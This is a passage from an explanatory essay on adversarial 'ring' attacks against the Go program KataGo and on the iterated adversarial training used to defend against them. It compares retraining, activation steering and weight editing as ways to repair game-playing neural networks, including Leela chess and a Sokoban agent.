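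Tseng and colleagues report that retraining raised an adversary's win rate against a defended KataGo from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computation used for the defence. They still think the defence had some value, since it made attacks harder and may have reduced the number that work.

### What guided the choice of positions

Wu chose the training positions based on the observation that KataGo misjudges groups that connect back to themselves. He couldn't have used the channels that Wang and colleagues later found inside the network, because they found them partly by comparing the attacked network with versions already trained on such groups. The repair therefore helped with the diagnosis.

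Wu's explanation of the error also seems to have mattered less than the description of it. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he gives an example that doesn't involve double counting. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false, but this rule fails for shapes such as the two-headed dragon. A network that relied on the rule would evaluate a living ring as dead. Counting eyes twice would cause the opposite error, making a doomed ring look safe.

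These errors go in opposite directions, but training on a wide range of ring positions should help with both, so we can't tell from its success which explanation is right. Wu didn't need to know before he started the training.

A rough idea of where training goes wrong is sometimes enough to repair a network. When Kong and colleagues added a perfect solver's answers to the training targets, their Chomp agent played perfectly on one board and nearly perfectly on a 9-by-10 board. In Connect Four, the agent made its first mistake later but still didn't play perfectly. Giving the Chomp agent several recent positions as input, without the solver's answers, wasn't enough to make it play perfectly. They found this repair without tracing any decision through the network, but it requires a perfect solver, and none exists for a full game of Go.

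### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The KataGo project spent only a small share of its training on rings, so Tseng and colleagues tested whether a more intensive effort would work. They alternated nine times between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a fixed copy of the adversary and the rest against itself.

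Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It usually still beat all the earlier adversaries too. But it rarely won every game, even against opponents that play Go very poorly.

The ninth version still often lost to the final adversary in the series, even with a large search. Training that adversary took only 26% as much computation as KataGo had used in total.

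In a separate test, the researchers trained an early adversary, which didn't yet attack rings, against the ninth version only. It learned to attack rings anyway, and won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of KataGo's computation. It won 13% even without searching. At 256 visits, it was winning more than 60% of games after about 500 days of computation on a single graphics processor. The original adversary had needed longer to start beating the undefended KataGo.

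This adversary rarely won once KataGo had 4,096 visits, and the adversary's training had stopped making progress by then. The nine rounds therefore protected KataGo against some ring attacks when it could search deeply, but not against the final adversary in the series.

*Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, describes how the separately trained adversary won one of its games. The adversary led KataGo into making bamboo joints, a normally efficient and very safe shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of those points, the owner plays on the other and connects the pairs. KataGo made its first bamboo joint at move 24 and two more by move 52, and by move 102 it had a large ring.

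The adversaries in the series also differed in the size and position of the ring and in the group they put inside it. People find these differences minor, and the defence is about equally difficult in each case. But learning to handle one kind of ring often didn't prepare KataGo for the next.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an early discussion of the attack, asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that training could remove or an endless supply of errors. The nine rounds look more like an endless supply. But a single faulty calculation could also produce this pattern, if training only taught the network exceptions for the rings it had trained on without fixing the calculation.

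### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Fights around a ring can vary in the number of liberties on each side, which liberties the groups share, the sizes of the eyes, whether there is a ko (a fight in which the players take turns capturing single stones) and how many groups are involved. He expects training will never cover every combination.

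If seven such features could each take three values, there would be 3⁷ = 2,187 kinds of ring fight. KataGo's training website recently listed about 133,000 new self-play games in a week. If 0.08% of them started from ring positions, that would be about 106 games, and covering every kind once would take 21 weeks. At 0.3%, it would take between five and six weeks. These estimates are rough because the real features aren't independent and many have more than three values, and one game of each kind would also be very little practice.

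KataGo's developers have continued to correct individual weaknesses. *Extra Networks*, KataGo's list of specially trained versions, recommends some caution with a privately trained network that was as strong as the official ones in April 2025. That network might not have the latest fixes for blind spots, because training to fix them was continuing through 2025. The page also says that Go networks in general are relatively weak at judging very large groups and races to capture them.

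New official networks followed in March and April 2026, and the larger one soon began generating self-play games. The March network was trained mostly on KataGo's public data, which presumably includes the ring games. The announcements describe the networks as very strong but don't cover how they handle rings. The latest published measurements seem to come from the attacks on the May 2024 network, so it isn't known how well the current networks would resist a new adversary.

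### The cost of a targeted repair

Extra training can damage a network if it covers too narrow a range of positions. Wu trained a KataGo network only on 9-by-9 boards for a few months, including many positions that the main network had misjudged. It became one of the strongest KataGo networks at that size, but the developers warn that it will have lost its accuracy on other sizes. Wu still found many lines with doubtful evaluations on 9-by-9 boards.

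A network trained to win ordinary games can also be weak in some positions. KataGo's list of networks includes a small one tuned for matches against very strong opponents, which may play badly when behind or in unfamiliar positions. Tests of a repair should therefore include ordinary games as well as the positions it was meant to correct.

### Whether finding the place shows where to make the repair

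No one seems to have published an experiment that changes M4 and K15, the two channels that Wang and colleagues linked to ring positions, and checks whether KataGo then saves its group. A simple first test would be to copy the channels' activations from a board with a broken ring to one with a complete ring. If this corrected KataGo's evaluation for many different rings, the channels would be a plausible place to make a repair.

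Even then, a better repair might be in a different part of the network. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined this problem in language models. Earlier researchers had used a form of activation patching to find the layers that seemed to store a fact, then edited the weights there to change it. Hase and colleagues also edited other layers and found that the patching results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit, and that edits could succeed in layers where the fact didn't seem to be stored.

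*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) partly answers this by showing that the result depends on how researchers choose which components to edit. Edits to the components that look up a fact held up better when the question changed form than edits to components chosen for their effect on the output. The models were also less likely to relearn the old fact. This suggests that researchers need to know what a component does, as well as how much it affects the answer.

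*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) is more directly relevant to KataGo's channels because it compares a model before and after training, in this case a language model that learned a board game through reinforcement learning. Training changed how prominently the middle layers represented whose turn it was. But when the researchers patched activations between 100 pairs of nearly identical boards, and separately steered the model, they found that the reorganised information alone didn't determine the move. The channels that changed most in KataGo could likewise be a side effect of learning about rings.

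Results from the game networks are mixed on how much the choice of layer matters. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, steering at layer 2 worked almost as well as steering near the end of the network. But in the blocked Sokoban corridors, the edit that worked best in one layer was much less effective in the next.

KataGo's error may also be hard to explain fully. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* expects that any overcounting of liberties would depend on the surrounding position. If so, a single edit to a liberty count could correct the evaluation of some rings but spoil the evaluation of others.

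### Steering and edited weights

Steering Leela away from caution is one of the few attempted repairs that came from studying the network's internal decisions. It also worked on puzzles the researchers hadn't used to choose it. But the gain on puzzles doesn't show what steering would do in ordinary games.

On the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones and lost about 1.5% of those that the network had solved. Suppose these rates held everywhere, and ignore the puzzles that no layer had solved. If f is the share of forgotten positions, steering would break even when

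0.624 f = 0.015 (1 − f)

which gives f ≈ 0.023, or 2.3%. Forgotten puzzles made up about 4.5% of the set, so steering helped. They are probably much rarer in ordinary games, where few positions contain a winning sacrifice, so the same push could easily do more harm than good. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly, which they aren't. A match between the steered and unsteered networks would give a better answer.

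This repair would also add little to the full program, because search already solves nearly all of the forgotten puzzles. Steering would be most useful when there is no time to search.

The study of forgotten puzzles suggests that starting some self-play games from positions like these puzzles may be a safer repair. Leela's search would usually give the network correct targets to learn from. Only a small share of games could start this way, because further training on puzzles alone made Miłosz and colleagues' chess network weaker in ordinary play.

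Taufeeque and colleagues' edit, which strengthened the weights that maintain the Sokoban agent's plan, comes closest to meeting the standard. It followed directly from the cause and worked, within limits, on boards larger than any in training. It would still need a test on ordinary levels, where plans are shorter and stronger weights could do more harm than good.

Most other internal changes have repaired little. The edits in CoinRun and the mazes could make mistakes more common but not less common, and Karvonen's skill direction only partly restored his chess model's play. Lin and colleagues don't propose a way to improve Leela's play.

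### Whether retraining needs a diagnosis

The case for repairing networks without a diagnosis is strong. An adversary can find weaknesses that no one has thought of, including ones that depend on normally good shapes such as bamboo joints. Training can then correct the network even if developers don't know which component was at fault. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

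In the nine rounds, training adversaries to find attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. The researchers suggest developing faster ways to find attacks, or training KataGo against a varied population of opponents so that it meets such strategies during normal training. Another option is to keep updating the program while an adversary is learning to beat it.

The effort this takes is also the best argument for diagnosis. If researchers knew which features of a ring confuse the network, they could write training positions directly and skip much of the search for attacks. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that carefully chosen positions teach a network more per game than playing against an adversary, although someone has to know enough Go to choose them. If researchers had discovered, for example, that KataGo treats loosely linked stones as part of a ring,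 they could have included rings joined by bamboo joints in its training before an adversary learned to build them.

But they might not have needed to look inside the network to discover this. Wu had already found that KataGo's misjudgement disappears when he edits a position to break the ring. A program could make such edits automatically to thousands of positions, keep those where the evaluation changes much more than it should, and add them to the training games. It would need a reliable way to tell which edits leave the correct result unchanged, such as a deep search checked by an expert. An internal diagnosis is worth doing only if it finds useful positions that this method misses, or finds them with less work.

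Researchers could test whether the diagnoses help with repairs by training three copies of KataGo on the same number of additional games. One copy would start those games from positions an adversary found, one from positions selected by breaking rings of stones, and one from positions selected using the network's activations. They would then use the same amount of computation to train a new adversary against each copy, and check how well each copy plays ordinary Go.
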